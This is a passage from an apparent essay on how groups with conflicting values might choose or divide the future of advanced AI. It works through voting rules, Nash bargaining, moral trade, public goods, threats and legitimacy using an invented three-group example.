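Once the scores are known, people can choose a rule for the trajectory it selects. The Hurried will argue for adding up the scores, which selects Race. The Excluded will cite Rawls and argue for leximin, which selects Joint project. The Cautious will argue for minimizing the maximum regret, which selects Treaty. Each group can cite respectable philosophers and may be sincere.

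Voting on which rule to use doesn't help. If the groups rank the rules by their results, majorities prefer the sum to regret, regret to leximin, and leximin to the sum, which repeats the original cycle. In a related result, the economist Semih Koray proved in 2000 that among rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimity, only dictatorships would always select themselves when a society used them to choose among rival rules.

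Agreeing on the rule early is the most promising solution. If the groups settle on one before anyone has scored or even listed the options, none of them can be sure whom it will favour. They could also adopt one rule for a long series of decisions, so that each group expects to win some of them. Both methods work less well for AI trajectories than for ordinary policy. The Cautious already know they are likely to fear the fastest option more than others do, so they can guess that a rule that ignores large losses will hurt them. And a single decision may matter more than all the others in the series combined.

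Groups that cannot agree on a rule can still test whether the result depends on it. The original Treaty wins under one of the three scoring rules. A version with a fund for poorer countries scores 58, 69 and 45, and wins under all three if it replaces the original. Its sum is 172, against 170 for Race. Its lowest score is 45, against 40 for Joint project. Its largest regret is 42, against 59 for Race and 60 for Joint project. The lead in the sum is fragile, since Race would win again if the Hurried raised all their scores by 5 percent. Majorities would also still cycle, because the Excluded prefer Race to either version of Treaty. But improving Treaty has probably brought the groups closer to a decision than arguing about the right rule would have.

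## Bargaining and compensation

The fund for poorer countries improved Treaty because two groups gave up a little and the third gained a lot. Groups can negotiate to find such changes. Unlike a vote, which can bind the people who lose it, a bargain needs every party's consent, so its result depends on what each party would get without a deal. The outcome without a deal is called the disagreement point, and a party's score for it is that party's fallback.

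### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for choosing among possible agreements. It follows from four conditions:

- No other possible agreement dominates the chosen one.
- If the parties are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
- Changing the scale on which a party reports its scores does not change the agreement.
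- Removing an agreement that the parties would not have chosen does not change their choice, as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

Only one rule meets all four. It discards any option that leaves a party below its fallback, and then picks the option with the largest product of gains. If u is a group's score for option A and d is its fallback, the three groups in the invented example would maximise

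(u₁(A) − d₁) × (u₂(A) − d₂) × (u₃(A) − d₃).

Suppose first that failed talks would lead to a war that every group scores at zero. The product of the groups' scores is 100 × 10 × 60 = 60,000 for Race, 60 × 70 × 35 = 147,000 for Treaty, and 40 × 50 × 70 = 140,000 for Joint project, so Treaty wins narrowly.

The rule compares proportional changes in each group's gain. Moving from Treaty to Joint project multiplies the Hurried group's gain by ⅔, the Cautious group's by 5/7 and the Excluded group's by 2. The product of these numbers is about 0.95, which is less than 1, so the move is not worthwhile under this rule.

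This is also why the rule does not depend on anyone's scale. If the Cautious double all their scores, every product doubles and Treaty still wins. If they add 50 points to everything, including their fallback, the extra points cancel in the subtraction. Changes like these altered the winner under the sum, leximin and regret rules. The absurd proposal to hand every frontier laboratory to the Excluded, which changed the winner under the regret rule, has a product of only 10,000, so Treaty still wins.

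The rule can't take account of how much each group has at stake, a drawback it shares with giving every group a range from 0 to 100.

Nash's proof also assumes that the parties can agree on a lottery. If they can, the best agreement in the example is a lottery with a 20 percent chance of Race, 52 percent of Treaty and 28 percent of Joint project. Its expected scores are about 62, 52 and 50, with a product of nearly 163,000. But like the maximal lottery, it has the drawback of a substantial chance of Race, so the rest of the example compares only definite options.

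The Nash solution describes bargaining strength better than fairness. If two people divide $100, and one values each dollar equally while the other values money by its square root, the solution gives the second person only a third because she is more afraid of ending up with nothing. Less patient parties also get worse terms in a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which parties take turns making offers and delay reduces what they can share. This would be bad for the Hurried.

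### Outside options

Now suppose that the Excluded can do fairly well without a deal, perhaps because freely available AI models give them many of the benefits. If their fallback rises to 30 and the others' stay at zero, Joint project wins easily, because the Excluded now gain only 5 points from Treaty but 40 from Joint project.

| Fallbacks (Hurried, Cautious, Excluded) | Race | Treaty | Joint project |
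|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 60,000 | 147,000 | 140,000 |
| 0, 0, 30 | 30,000 | 21,000 | 80,000 |
| 50, 0, 0 | 30,000 | 24,500 | Hurried refuse |
| 50, 45, 30 | Cautious refuse | 1,250 | Hurried refuse |

Each party's ratings of the three trajectories are the same in every row, so only the fallbacks change the result. Even a small difference in fallbacks can change it. When the other fallbacks are zero, Joint project overtakes Treaty once the Excluded have a fallback of just over 3 points.

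A party therefore has an incentive to exaggerate how well it would do alone, as Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. It may also spend money to make the claim true. A government that builds its own frontier laboratory gets better terms in talks about a joint one, so it may build one even if it would prefer that nobody raced. If several governments do this, they end up racing. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his model to cases in which parties can also make threats.

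### Which disagreement point is fair

The status quo is a natural choice of fallback, because people are unlikely to sign a deal that leaves them worse off than having none. But AI development will continue during the talks, so nobody can choose to keep today's situation. In the example, if the leading powers fail to agree, the result is Patchwork slowdown, which gives the fallbacks in the last row of the table. Treaty is then the only option that every group would accept. The Excluded gain only 5 points because they were already badly off. A bargain that starts from the status quo carries any existing unfairness into the future.

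If talks fail, an uncontrolled race may be the more realistic outcome. The Hurried would then have no reason to bargain, because Race is their favourite outcome and no agreement can offer them more. They might bargain if they came to think worse of racing. *Servant of Many Masters* argues that everyone loses when nations race to build powerful military AI (Critch and Russell, 2017). On this view, evidence about the dangers of a race could do more to bring about an agreement than a better offer would.

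Equal shares would remove the advantage of owning a laboratory. One version gives each group a one-in-three chance of choosing the trajectory, so each group's fallback is its average score across Race, Treaty and Joint project. The three groups' fallbacks are about 67, 43 and 55, and no trajectory gives every group at least its fallback. A more basic problem is that nobody would hold this lottery if the talks failed, so a group that would do better by leaving can leave, whatever its fair share would have been.

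It helps to use two disagreement points for different purposes. What each party would realistically get without a deal shows whether they are likely to sign and keep one. Equal shares, or some other fair starting point, show who has gained from an unfair advantage and might owe the others something.

A more mechanical approach sets each party's fallback at the lowest score it gives any option on the list. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, warn that this can let an option nobody should choose affect the outcome. In the example, with Patchwork slowdown on the list, the lowest scores are 40, 10 and 30, and Treaty wins with a product of 6,000. Without it, the Excluded group's lowest score rises to 35, their score for Treaty. Each of the three remaining options then gives some group no gain, so all three products are zero.

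### Putting a package together

Negotiators can also change the options. Suppose they amend Joint project in two ways. The Hurried get early access to medical uses of AI, and the Cautious get a veto over unsafe deployments. One possible breakdown of the effects is:

| | Hurried | Cautious | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Early medical access | +27 | −3 | −4 |
| Safety veto | −5 | +25 | −5 |
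| Package | 62 | 72 | 61 |

The package dominates Treaty, including the version with a fund for poorer countries. It also ends the majority cycle, because it beats Race and the original Joint project by two groups to one. It has the largest sum, the highest lowest score and the smallest maximum regret. Its Nash product is about 272,000 when all fallbacks are zero, and is the highest of any option both in that case and with every set of fallbacks in the earlier table.

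The extra value arises because the groups care about different things. Early medicine matters a great deal to the Hurried and the veto matters a great deal to the Cautious, while each amendment harms the other two groups only a little. Neither would pass easily alone, since each harms two groups, but together they raise the Hurried and the Cautious by 22 points each. If every group wanted the same thing, such as a larger share of a fixed budget, they could not make this kind of trade.

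The Excluded lose 9 points compared with the original Joint project. They might still agree, because the other two groups both prefer Treaty to the original, and Treaty would give the Excluded only 35. But the Excluded prefer the package to Race by only one point. If the Hurried offered them free shares in the AI firms, and this changed the scores for Race to 97, 10 and 63, a majority would choose Race over the package. A society that wants to keep a package may have to agree not to reopen it by a simple majority vote.

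Good packages can be hard to find because even ten optional clauses allow 1,024 combinations, and negotiators can discuss only a few. On the Effective Altruism Forum, tylermjohn calls for an AI "bargain solver" that would help groups divide what they want so that each gets as much as possible. He thinks existing experiments, which align AI with the written conclusions of citizens' assemblies, make too little use of AI tools. A solver would need to know what each party values most, but a party that reveals this may have to concede more to get it. The parties would also have to trust whoever built the solver.

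### When a promise of compensation is credible

Economists sometimes judge a policy by the Kaldor-Hicks test, which it passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay. The test has some appeal when a society makes many small decisions, because the losers from one may gain from the next. After a single permanent decision, there is no next decision to make up the loss, so losers who are not compensated stay worse off.

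The package therefore depends on trust. If the medicine never arrives but the veto remains, the Hurried are left with 40 − 5 = 35 points. If q is the probability that they receive it, they prefer the package to Treaty only when

35 + 27q > 60,

that is, when q is above about 93 percent. The Cautious similarly need to be at least 92 percent sure of their veto. A package that looks better than Treaty for everyone on paper can lose to it after modest doubts.

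Ordinary contracts rely on courts and on each side's wish to do business again. These may not restrain a party that controls superintelligence, because it might no longer need its partners or fear the courts. Compensation is more credible if recipients get it before they lose their bargaining power, or if they hold something the other side can't easily take back. For example, the Cautious could keep one of several digital keys required to run the system, and the Hurried could receive medical tools during the pause.

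A safeguard for one group can create a risk for another. If the veto covers every deployment, the Cautious can use it to block the medicine. The agreement could limit the veto to named dangers and list the approved medical uses, but then the Cautious would have no protection from a danger that nobody had named. An independent panel could decide the unclear cases if both groups trusted its members.

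### When the gains are very large

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI could make agreements much easier by creating so much to share. He calls a future "Paretotopian" if it leaves nearly everyone better off than now and almost nobody worse off. In AI Prospects' *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he compares dividing a fixed stock of resources with dividing one that grows about a thousandfold within the period for which decision-makers plan.

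He assumes that people value resources roughly on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling is worth the same. Imagine two powers that each hold half of the world's resources. Each can share the growth equally or try to seize 90 percent of the new total. If the attempt leads to a conflict that leaves the aggressor with only what it started with, the choice looks like this:

| Growth in total resources | Value of an equal share | Value of a 90 percent share | Highest conflict risk worth running |
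|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59 percent |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8 percent |

Each value is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a power's resources to what it had before. With modest growth, seizing the larger share more than doubles the benefit, so a power might accept a high risk of conflict. With thousandfold growth, seizing the larger share adds less than a tenth to the benefit, so even an 8 percent risk of a conflict that destroyed nearly everything would be too high.

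Drexler thinks the logarithmic scale understates the effect. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would probably care much more about an increase to $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, although both are doublings. He also stresses that the parties must treat the whole expansion as one decision. If resources grow in stages and the parties renegotiate each time, they face a new temptation at every stage. So this argument favours agreeing early on the final shares.

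Even growth on this scale leaves people competing for status. Drexler replies that large differences in wealth can exist alongside a high standard of living for everyone, but he accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem. Security is also a problem, because a power with 90 percent of the resources might be able to conquer one with 10 percent. He claims that the weaker side could still defend itself if the parties chose the right technologies, but leaves the argument for this to other work.

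Some people want more than abundance could provide. tylermjohn says that what he values most would take a great many stars, which other people could also use. He puts the chance of suitably ideal trade between people with different values at about one in 20, and expects that he would not get much of what he wants even if such trade happened. In the example, money could pay for the Hurried group's medicine, but more money would not give the Excluded a say in how the project operates.

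### Bargaining over disagreements about facts

The Hurried and the Cautious disagree about how dangerous AI is, and they can use this disagreement to make a deal. Harsanyi's theorem supports giving each party a fixed weight, but only if the parties assign the same probabilities to events. Critch and Russell show that parties with different beliefs can do better by letting the weights change.

In their illustration, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If they agree to split it, each gets 20. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the bet before they see the cake. No robot that gives their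 interests fixed weights can offer them both this expectation.

The general result applies to any system that acts for several parties over time, such as a joint AI programme or a company. An agreement that no other dominates, by the parties' own expectations, must do two things. It must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs, updated on what has happened. It must also multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave to those events:

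new weight ∝ starting weight × probability given to what happened.

Suppose the Hurried think a serious warning incident in the next five years has a probability of 10 percent, and the Cautious think 40 percent. The two groups start with equal weights. If the incident happens, their weights become 0.5 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.4, a ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of the Cautious. If it doesn't, they become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.6, a ratio of 3 to 2 in favour of the Hurried.

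To see why both might sign, imagine that the groups share control of the programme's pace in proportion to these weights. After an incident the Hurried hold 20 percent of the control, and without one they hold 60 percent. By their own beliefs they expect

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 60 = 56 percent.

The Cautious expect 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40, which is also 56 percent. Each group expects more than the half it would get from a fixed equal split. These expected shares can't both be right, since the actual shares always add up to 100 percent.

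The rule gives more influence over values to whoever predicts events better, which Critch admits is a little counterintuitive. The Hurried may be wrong about the risk of an incident, but this does not make their lives less important. Repeated surprises could also leave them with almost no influence. After three incidents, each with the same probabilities, equal weights would become 1 to 64. Those who lose influence might include children who had no part in the forecast.

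The result also assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree. A party should be wary of betting against someone who has evidence it lacks. A laboratory may have seen test results that outsiders have not, so the Excluded could easily lose a bet with its owners. Critch suggests that parties might trade influence for information instead. The result doesn't determine the starting weights, and an agreement that serves only one party can still meet the result's conditions.

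Such a deal would be hard to keep. Critch and Russell say that it could help negotiations provided the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. After an incident, the Hurried would hold 20 percent of the control instead of half. If they still had their own laboratories and expected to do better alone, they would have good reason to leave. They might also hide the event or deny that it counted as an incident, and the Cautious might exaggerate a minor failure.

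Smaller bets would be easier to honor, though they would give up some of the expected gains. The agreement could define an incident in advance, let an independent body judge it, and guarantee each group a minimum weight. The change could also take effect automatically, for example through a longer safety review before each deployment. The Hurried would then lose some speed instead of most of their influence.

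### One person with several moral views

Philosophers apply the same tools when a person is unsure which moral theory is correct. Bostrom (2009) suggested the moral parliament for this purpose, but only as a metaphor. Newberry and Ord develop the idea further in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain, trade votes and propose compromises before voting.

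In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 percent confidence in a view that counts only human welfare and favours the pie. She has 30 percent confidence in a view that also counts vertebrates, 10 percent in one that counts all animals, and 20 percent in one that forbids eating pork. If she followed the view she has most confidence in, she would choose the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would choose the linguine, which has a 50 percent chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegates strongly object to it.

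The delegates bargain believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. Even a large party then has reason to make concessions to a small one. The parliament actually chooses the option with the most votes, so that an option with fewer votes can't win by chance. This trick works because the delegates are imaginary, but members of a real assembly would soon notice it. A society that wanted the same incentives would have to hold a real lottery and accept the result.

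Majority cycles can also appear when the parliament decides issues separately. Delegates could avoid them by settling all the issues in one huge bargain, but nobody could work out what that bargain would be.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the Nash solution instead of a vote, with each theory's gain raised to the power of the person's confidence in it:

(u₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(A) − d₂)^p₂ × …

The outcome of a bargain can depend on which decisions it covers. Suppose Jenny thinks utilitarianism and common-sense morality are equally likely to be right. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. The theories conflict on both decisions, but the donation matters much more under utilitarianism, and the killing matters much more under common-sense morality. If Jenny takes the decisions separately,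 the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, she can let the two die and give the money to preventing extinction, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 under each theory. The package that combined medical access with a veto produced the same kind of gain.

Oddly, the Nash solution may rank splitting a donation between poverty and animal welfare equally with a weighted coin toss for the whole sum, though few people who like splitting would be content with the toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that their bargaining approach is worse than at least one version of its main rival, which adds up each theory's scores, weighted by the person's confidence in that theory. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a variant that gives each theory a share of the person's resources to bargain with.

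The exponents also help when groups bargain. Without them, the Excluded could gain by splitting into two delegations. With zero fallbacks, their gain would count twice in the product, and Joint project would beat Treaty by 9.8 million to about 5.1 million. If each delegation's exponent is its share of the population, splitting a delegation changes nothing. A population four times as large as each of the others then gets four times the weight of each, however many delegations it sends, and Joint project wins unless the negotiators find a better package.

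## Dividing the future among groups with different values

Voting, scoring and bargaining all end with one trajectory for everybody. Groups whose values still conflict could instead each shape a different part of the future. This becomes more plausible if advanced AI lets people settle other stars and galaxies, since there would then be far more to divide than on Earth.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as any trade that is possible because the parties hold different moral views. He imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals do not matter morally. Paul agrees to give up meat, and in return Victoria starts giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have made the change for its own sake, but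 each thinks the agreement makes the world better.

Even people who want opposite things can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Since the donations would largely cancel out, both might prefer to send the whole $2,000 to the charity Oxfam. This can work even if each thinks their own campaign uses money twice as well as the other. In Rebecca's eyes, the two political donations together then help her side as much as $500 would alone. If a dollar given to Oxfam does v times as much good as a dollar given to her campaign, she gains from the swap when

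2,000 × v > 500,

that is, when v is above a quarter.

Some voters made trades like this during the 2000 American presidential election. Websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely fought states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones, so that each could vote for the other's candidate. Gore gained votes where they might decide the result, and Nader's national total stayed the same.

The main obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul has really stopped eating meat, and he could reassure her by leaving a deposit that he would lose if she caught him cheating. She also has to believe that he would not have stopped anyway. Ord thinks contract law cannot solve this second problem, because even Paul may not know what he would have done otherwise. Negotiators dividing the future would face the same difficulty, since a government might sell a promise not to build something it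 had already decided not to build.

### Which groups gain

In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in moral trade than in everyone coming to share the same values. In their main example, most people want something close to a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. If the first group shaped the Milky Way and the second shaped every other galaxy people could ever reach, each would get nearly everything it wanted.

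Dividing resources can satisfy two groups almost completely if they value resources differently. Suppose that 1 percent of all resources completely satisfies one group, while the other group's satisfaction is proportional to its share. A split of 1 to 99 gives the first group 100 percent of what it wants and the second 99 percent. If both groups' satisfaction is proportional to their share, any gain for one is a loss for the other. An equal split gives them 50 percent each, and both can do better only if the same resources can serve both. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build a shared society whose members were very blissful and very wise. If this society gave each group 80 percent of what it could get by using all the resources for its own values alone, both would prefer it to an equal split.

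| Values of the two groups | Equal split | Best agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One satisfied with 1 percent, one proportional | 100 and 50 percent | 100 and 99 percent |
| Both proportional, no shared use | 50 and 50 percent | 50 and 50 percent |
| Both proportional, a shared use worth 80 percent to each | 50 and 50 percent | 80 and 80 percent |

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect few shared uses of resources to be as good as this. The most efficient way to produce bliss is probably very specific, and so is the most efficient way to produce wisdom, so a society designed for both may be mediocre at each. If it achieved less than half of what either group could achieve with all the resources, that group would do better with half the resources to itself.

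Trade therefore helps most when groups want different things from resources. One group may want habitable planets while another wants to preserve beautiful regions of space. Groups may also differ in how much they care about being near Earth, how soon they want their share, and how willing they are to take a distant galaxy that aliens might already have settled. Groups with similar values may gain least. Two people who worship different gods can't worship both at once, so each may gain more from a deal with an environmentalist. Two groups that both want to maximise happiness but disagree about which experiences are best are in much the same position.

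The timing of the agreement matters too. Most people today want things that a very rich society could easily provide, such as better health and a comfortable home. Once they have these, they may care mainly about things they can never have enough of, such as more galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a bargain made now could satisfy some people much more fully than the same bargain made later.

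In the invented example, division can't settle the choice between Race and Treaty. If the Hurried race on one continent while the Cautious hold back on another, a catastrophe could kill both groups, and the arrangement would look much like Patchwork slowdown. Division could help afterwards, if all three groups survive the development of superintelligence. The Hurried can have everything they want, mainly long and healthy lives, with 2 percent of the resources, and the Excluded can with 5 percent. The Cautious want as many flourishing descendants as possible, so how much they get of what they want is proportional to their share of the resources. Equal thirds would give them 33 percent of what they want. If they instead received the 93 percent that the other two groups don't need, they would get 93 percent of what they want, and the others would still have everything they want. The Hurried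 could also take their share first, because they care more about when it arrives.

However, a group with more than it can use has no reason to sell the surplus. The Cautious would have to offer something else, such as help with a project the others care about, or rely on their goodwill.

### Goods that everyone wants a little

Even a perfect shared use can only double what two proportional groups get, from 50 to 100 percent each. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, describes a kind of agreement on moral public goods that could achieve far more. These are things that many people want to exist for moral reasons but nobody wants enough to pay for alone. An end to factory farming may be one.

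Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, worth 1,000 points to them and nothing to anyone else, or with flourishing civilisations, worth 1 point to everyone. Acting alone, each person chooses simulations and gets 1,000 points. If they all choose civilisations, each gets 1 point per galaxy, or 1,000,000 points. In general, people who agree to switch to civilisations are all better off if the number who join is greater than the ratio of the value each places on their own simulations to the value they place on civilisations, which here is 1,000.

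But each person would do better still by letting the others switch. Someone who kept the simulations while everyone else built civilisations would get

1,000 + 999,999 = 1,000,999 points.

A contract that takes effect only if all million people sign would remove this temptation, but a single refusal would block it. If only 90 percent had to sign, few would have a reason to, because one signature would almost never decide whether the contract took effect. People might even alter their minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it. The Forethought researchers at first expected voluntary contracts to work. They now prefer a government that taxes people and spends the money on shared goods that voters choose, although minorities would pay for things they do not value.

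This is also an argument for spreading power widely. A dictator with the same tastes would spend everything on simulations, since nobody else would share the cost of anything better. Spreading power among millions of independent realms would not help either if no authority could tax them all. The argument may not apply generally. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes however much good each dollar does, so they would not give more if each dollar did more good. People might also jointly fund something worthless or harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

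People may cooperate only within groups smaller than all of humanity. Suppose a nationalist values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as benefits to the world. This person would value a deal among a billion compatriots at 100 billion, but a deal among all 10 billion people at only 10 billion.

### Many communities under one framework

People could also divide the future into communities smaller than galaxies. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that no single society would be best for everyone. He wanted a framework in which people could form communities, live by their own rules and leave when they wished, but could not impose their way of life on others. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, applies this framework to life after advanced AI. He claims the framework is the closest thing to a consensus about a good future among several research communities,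 including effective altruists and AI alignment researchers. This is his reading of their work, and it doesn't show what the wider public wants.

Ramsahoye distinguishes possible futures by how well communities preserve their cultures and how easily people and ideas can cross their borders. Nozick's ideal needs strong cultures and open borders. If borders are open but cultures are weak, one expansionist culture may absorb the rest, perhaps with AI propaganda tailored to each person's weaknesses. Communities with closed borders may survive but trap their members. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of the article, argues that defences against absorption tend to create this second danger. A community that filters out propaganda may also block news of better places to live, and nobody knows whether filters could reliably distinguish the two.

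The present world is far from this ideal. Most people can't move freely to another country, and existing states own the vast majority of land, so a dissatisfied group has almost nowhere to found a new society. Space settlement would ease the shortage of land, but people would still have to decide what communities may do to their own members.

### Harm, exit and created minds

A strict rule of non-interference would protect a community that tortures some of its members just as it would protect one that merely has strange customs. Ramsahoye would make the rule conditional on people's freedom to enter and leave, and allow targeted, non-violent intervention against a regime that traps its people. But an authority able to intervene in any community could impose its own values on all of them. A short list of protected rights would limit its power, if the communities could agree on the list.

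The freedom to leave gives little protection to people who do not know about the alternatives, cannot afford the journey or would have to abandon their families. Distance could also make it useless. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so someone born there would need at least 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way.

Children do not choose the community they are born into, and by the time they can leave, their upbringing has shaped what they want. A rule for all communities could guarantee every child some outside education, but a strict religious community might see this as an attack on its way of life.

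Created minds make the problem harder. Ramsahoye warns that a community could design members who never want to leave, so nobody would go even if its borders were completely open. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the related possibility of digital minds whose servitude might be bad even if they served willingly and enjoyed it. In an online discussion, one defender of giving every person a private utopia conceded that owners could fill theirs with low-status people to dominate, but still thought the proposal far better than losing the future to an AI with alien goals. A rule about which minds people may create protects those minds only if it applies everywhere, so groups that divide the universe would still have to make some decisions together.

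Some groups also care about what happens outside their own territory. Suppose the Cautious think that servile digital minds are as bad as flourishing minds are good, and another group fills half of the galaxies with servile minds. Even if the Cautious make the best use of their own half, the total value by their standards is 50 − 50 = 0. Moral trade may solve this if the other group is not strongly attached to servitude. Treating digital minds well might require few extra resources, so a minority that cared about them could compensate the majority for doing it. A group that valued servitude for its own sake would demand much more in return.

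Paying people to stop doing something can also encourage others to start. Ord gives the example of a man who thinks animals have no moral value and starts eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop.

### Threats

Someone who makes a threat uses the same incentive deliberately. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Both sides of a fair trade are glad to have the chance to trade, but Bob would probably prefer that Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

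Threats that people carry out could destroy much of the value of the future. Suppose that groups spend 99 percent of all resources on good things and 1 percent on carrying out threats. On a moral view that counts a unit of harm 100 times as much as a unit of benefit, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that most of the moral views they consider are sensitive to such losses, and they recommend trying hard to prevent threats even if this requires sacrifices. They are not sure that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who do make them.

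Some bargaining procedures reward cruelty even if nobody makes a threat. The essay *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* concerns a form of coherent extrapolated volition in which delegates for every person negotiate over what a superintelligent AI should do. Yudkowsky had proposed that if the delegates fail to agree, one person picked at random should decide alone. This disagreement point gives everyone an equal chance of deciding, but it is terrible for anyone whom even a few people want to hurt.

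In an example from an online discussion of the problem, nine heretics and one fanatic can produce 20 cakes and a large amount of torture. A heretic's score is the cake he gets minus the torture he suffers. The fanatic's score is his own cake, plus the heretics' torture, minus the heretics' cake. If the fanatic can keep things as they are, he will refuse an equal split of 2 cakes each, which would give him 2 − 18 = −16. He will accept 11 cakes for himself and one for each heretic, which would give him 11 − 9 = 2. Without torture, any deal he accepts must give him at least as much cake as the nine heretics get together.

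The lottery makes the heretics' position much worse. Suppose that, if he were picked, the fanatic would take all the cakes and inflict 1,000 units of torture on each heretic, while a heretic would simply take all the cakes. The fallbacks are then

each heretic: 0.1 × 20 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −98

the fanatic: 0.1 × (20 + 9,000) − 0.9 × 20 = 884.

Even if the fanatic gets every cake, he will reject any deal with less than 864 units of torture in total, or an average of 96 per heretic. The heretics would accept 96 each because they expect 98 each if the talks fail. The more harm the fanatic would do with absolute power, the better the deal he can get. Yudkowsky later agreed that this was reason enough not to start from such a lottery.

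Participants in these discussions have suggested several repairs:

- Forbid any action that leaves someone worse off than if nobody had built the AI. This rules out the torture, but it may rule out everything else as well. Suppose one person sincerely thinks that an AI which leaves heretics unpunished is unethical, and would rather have no AI at all. He vetoes every plan that spares the heretics, and they veto every plan that does not. Among billions of people, one such pair is enough.
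- Compare each action with what would happen if the AI existed but did nothing. Nobody could then object to its existence, but someone who tolerates an idle AI may still object once it acts without punishing anyone.
- Ignore wishes for other people to suffer. A fanatic could still demand a particular treatment for heretics without describing it as suffering, and someone would have to decide which demands to ignore.
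- Give each person a meaningful say over other people's wishes about them, as *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* recommends. The heretics could then reject the fanatic's plans for them. But many wishes concern several people at once, who may disagree.
- Bargain twice. In the first round, everyone negotiates as if all other people's experiences were already ideal, so a wish to hurt them has no effect. The result becomes the fallback for a second round, in which all wishes count. If failure in the first round would be equally bad for all ten, they would agree on 2 cakes each, and no heretic would accept anything worse in the second. One critic replied that a person might want to live through someone else's suffering in every detail, which would make it part of his own experience.

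These suggestions are informal, and there is little published research to compare them with. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in August 2025 that public writing on threats was very limited, and that they had not looked closely at the problem themselves despite its importance. Researchers hesitate to publish because learning about the subject can make people more likely to use threats. In one of the few public proposals, Tobias Baumann suggested in 2018 that an agent should adopt an extra "surrogate" goal of little real importance, so that anyone threatening it would target that goal instead.

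### Who starts with what

Trade can leave groups better off than their starting shares alone would, but it doesn't make those shares fair. If one group took a galaxy by force, selling it later may benefit both buyer and seller, but the seizure would still be unfair. The starting shares matter most for groups with proportional values. If two such groups have no shared use for their resources, the one that starts with 90 percent also ends with about 90 percent. An easily satisfied group needs much less, but if it has nothing to sell, it can't buy even 1 percent. It then depends on others' willingness to help when doing so requires very little sacrifice, which Bostrom and colleagues call epsilon-magnanimity.

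In the example, dividing resources by ownership of frontier laboratories would leave the Excluded with nothing. Equal shares for each group would give them a third. Equal shares for each person would give them two-thirds if they had four times as many members as each of the other groups. All three rules let the parties trade afterwards, so the possibility of trade doesn't favor any of them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that if only a few people hold power when bargaining begins, the best moral views are less likely to be represented among them. People not yet born and digital minds not yet created will own nothing then and can't bargain. Unless those dividing the resources reserve a share for them, they will depend on whoever receives the resources.

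## Standards for a fair and legitimate procedure

Any method of choosing a trajectory gives some people a future they did not want. They may accept it, or they may obstruct it, leave the agreement or build a rival system. A procedure is legitimate if people have good reason to accept its results even when they dislike them.

### Why losers accept a result

The losers of an ordinary election can expect another chance to win. *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib's August 2026 essay defending markets and democracy for the far future, repeats this point from Popper and the political scientist Adam Przeworski.

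The explanation depends on how likely a reversal is. Suppose that Race wins a vote in the invented example. The Cautious score it at 10, and they expect that obstructing it would leave them with 30. A later vote may replace Race with Treaty, which they score at 70. If p is the probability of this, and they care mainly about the years after that vote, they should accept defeat when

70p + 10(1 − p) > 30,

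that is, when p is above a third. If Race locks in its own institutions, p is zero and they have no reason of this kind to give way.

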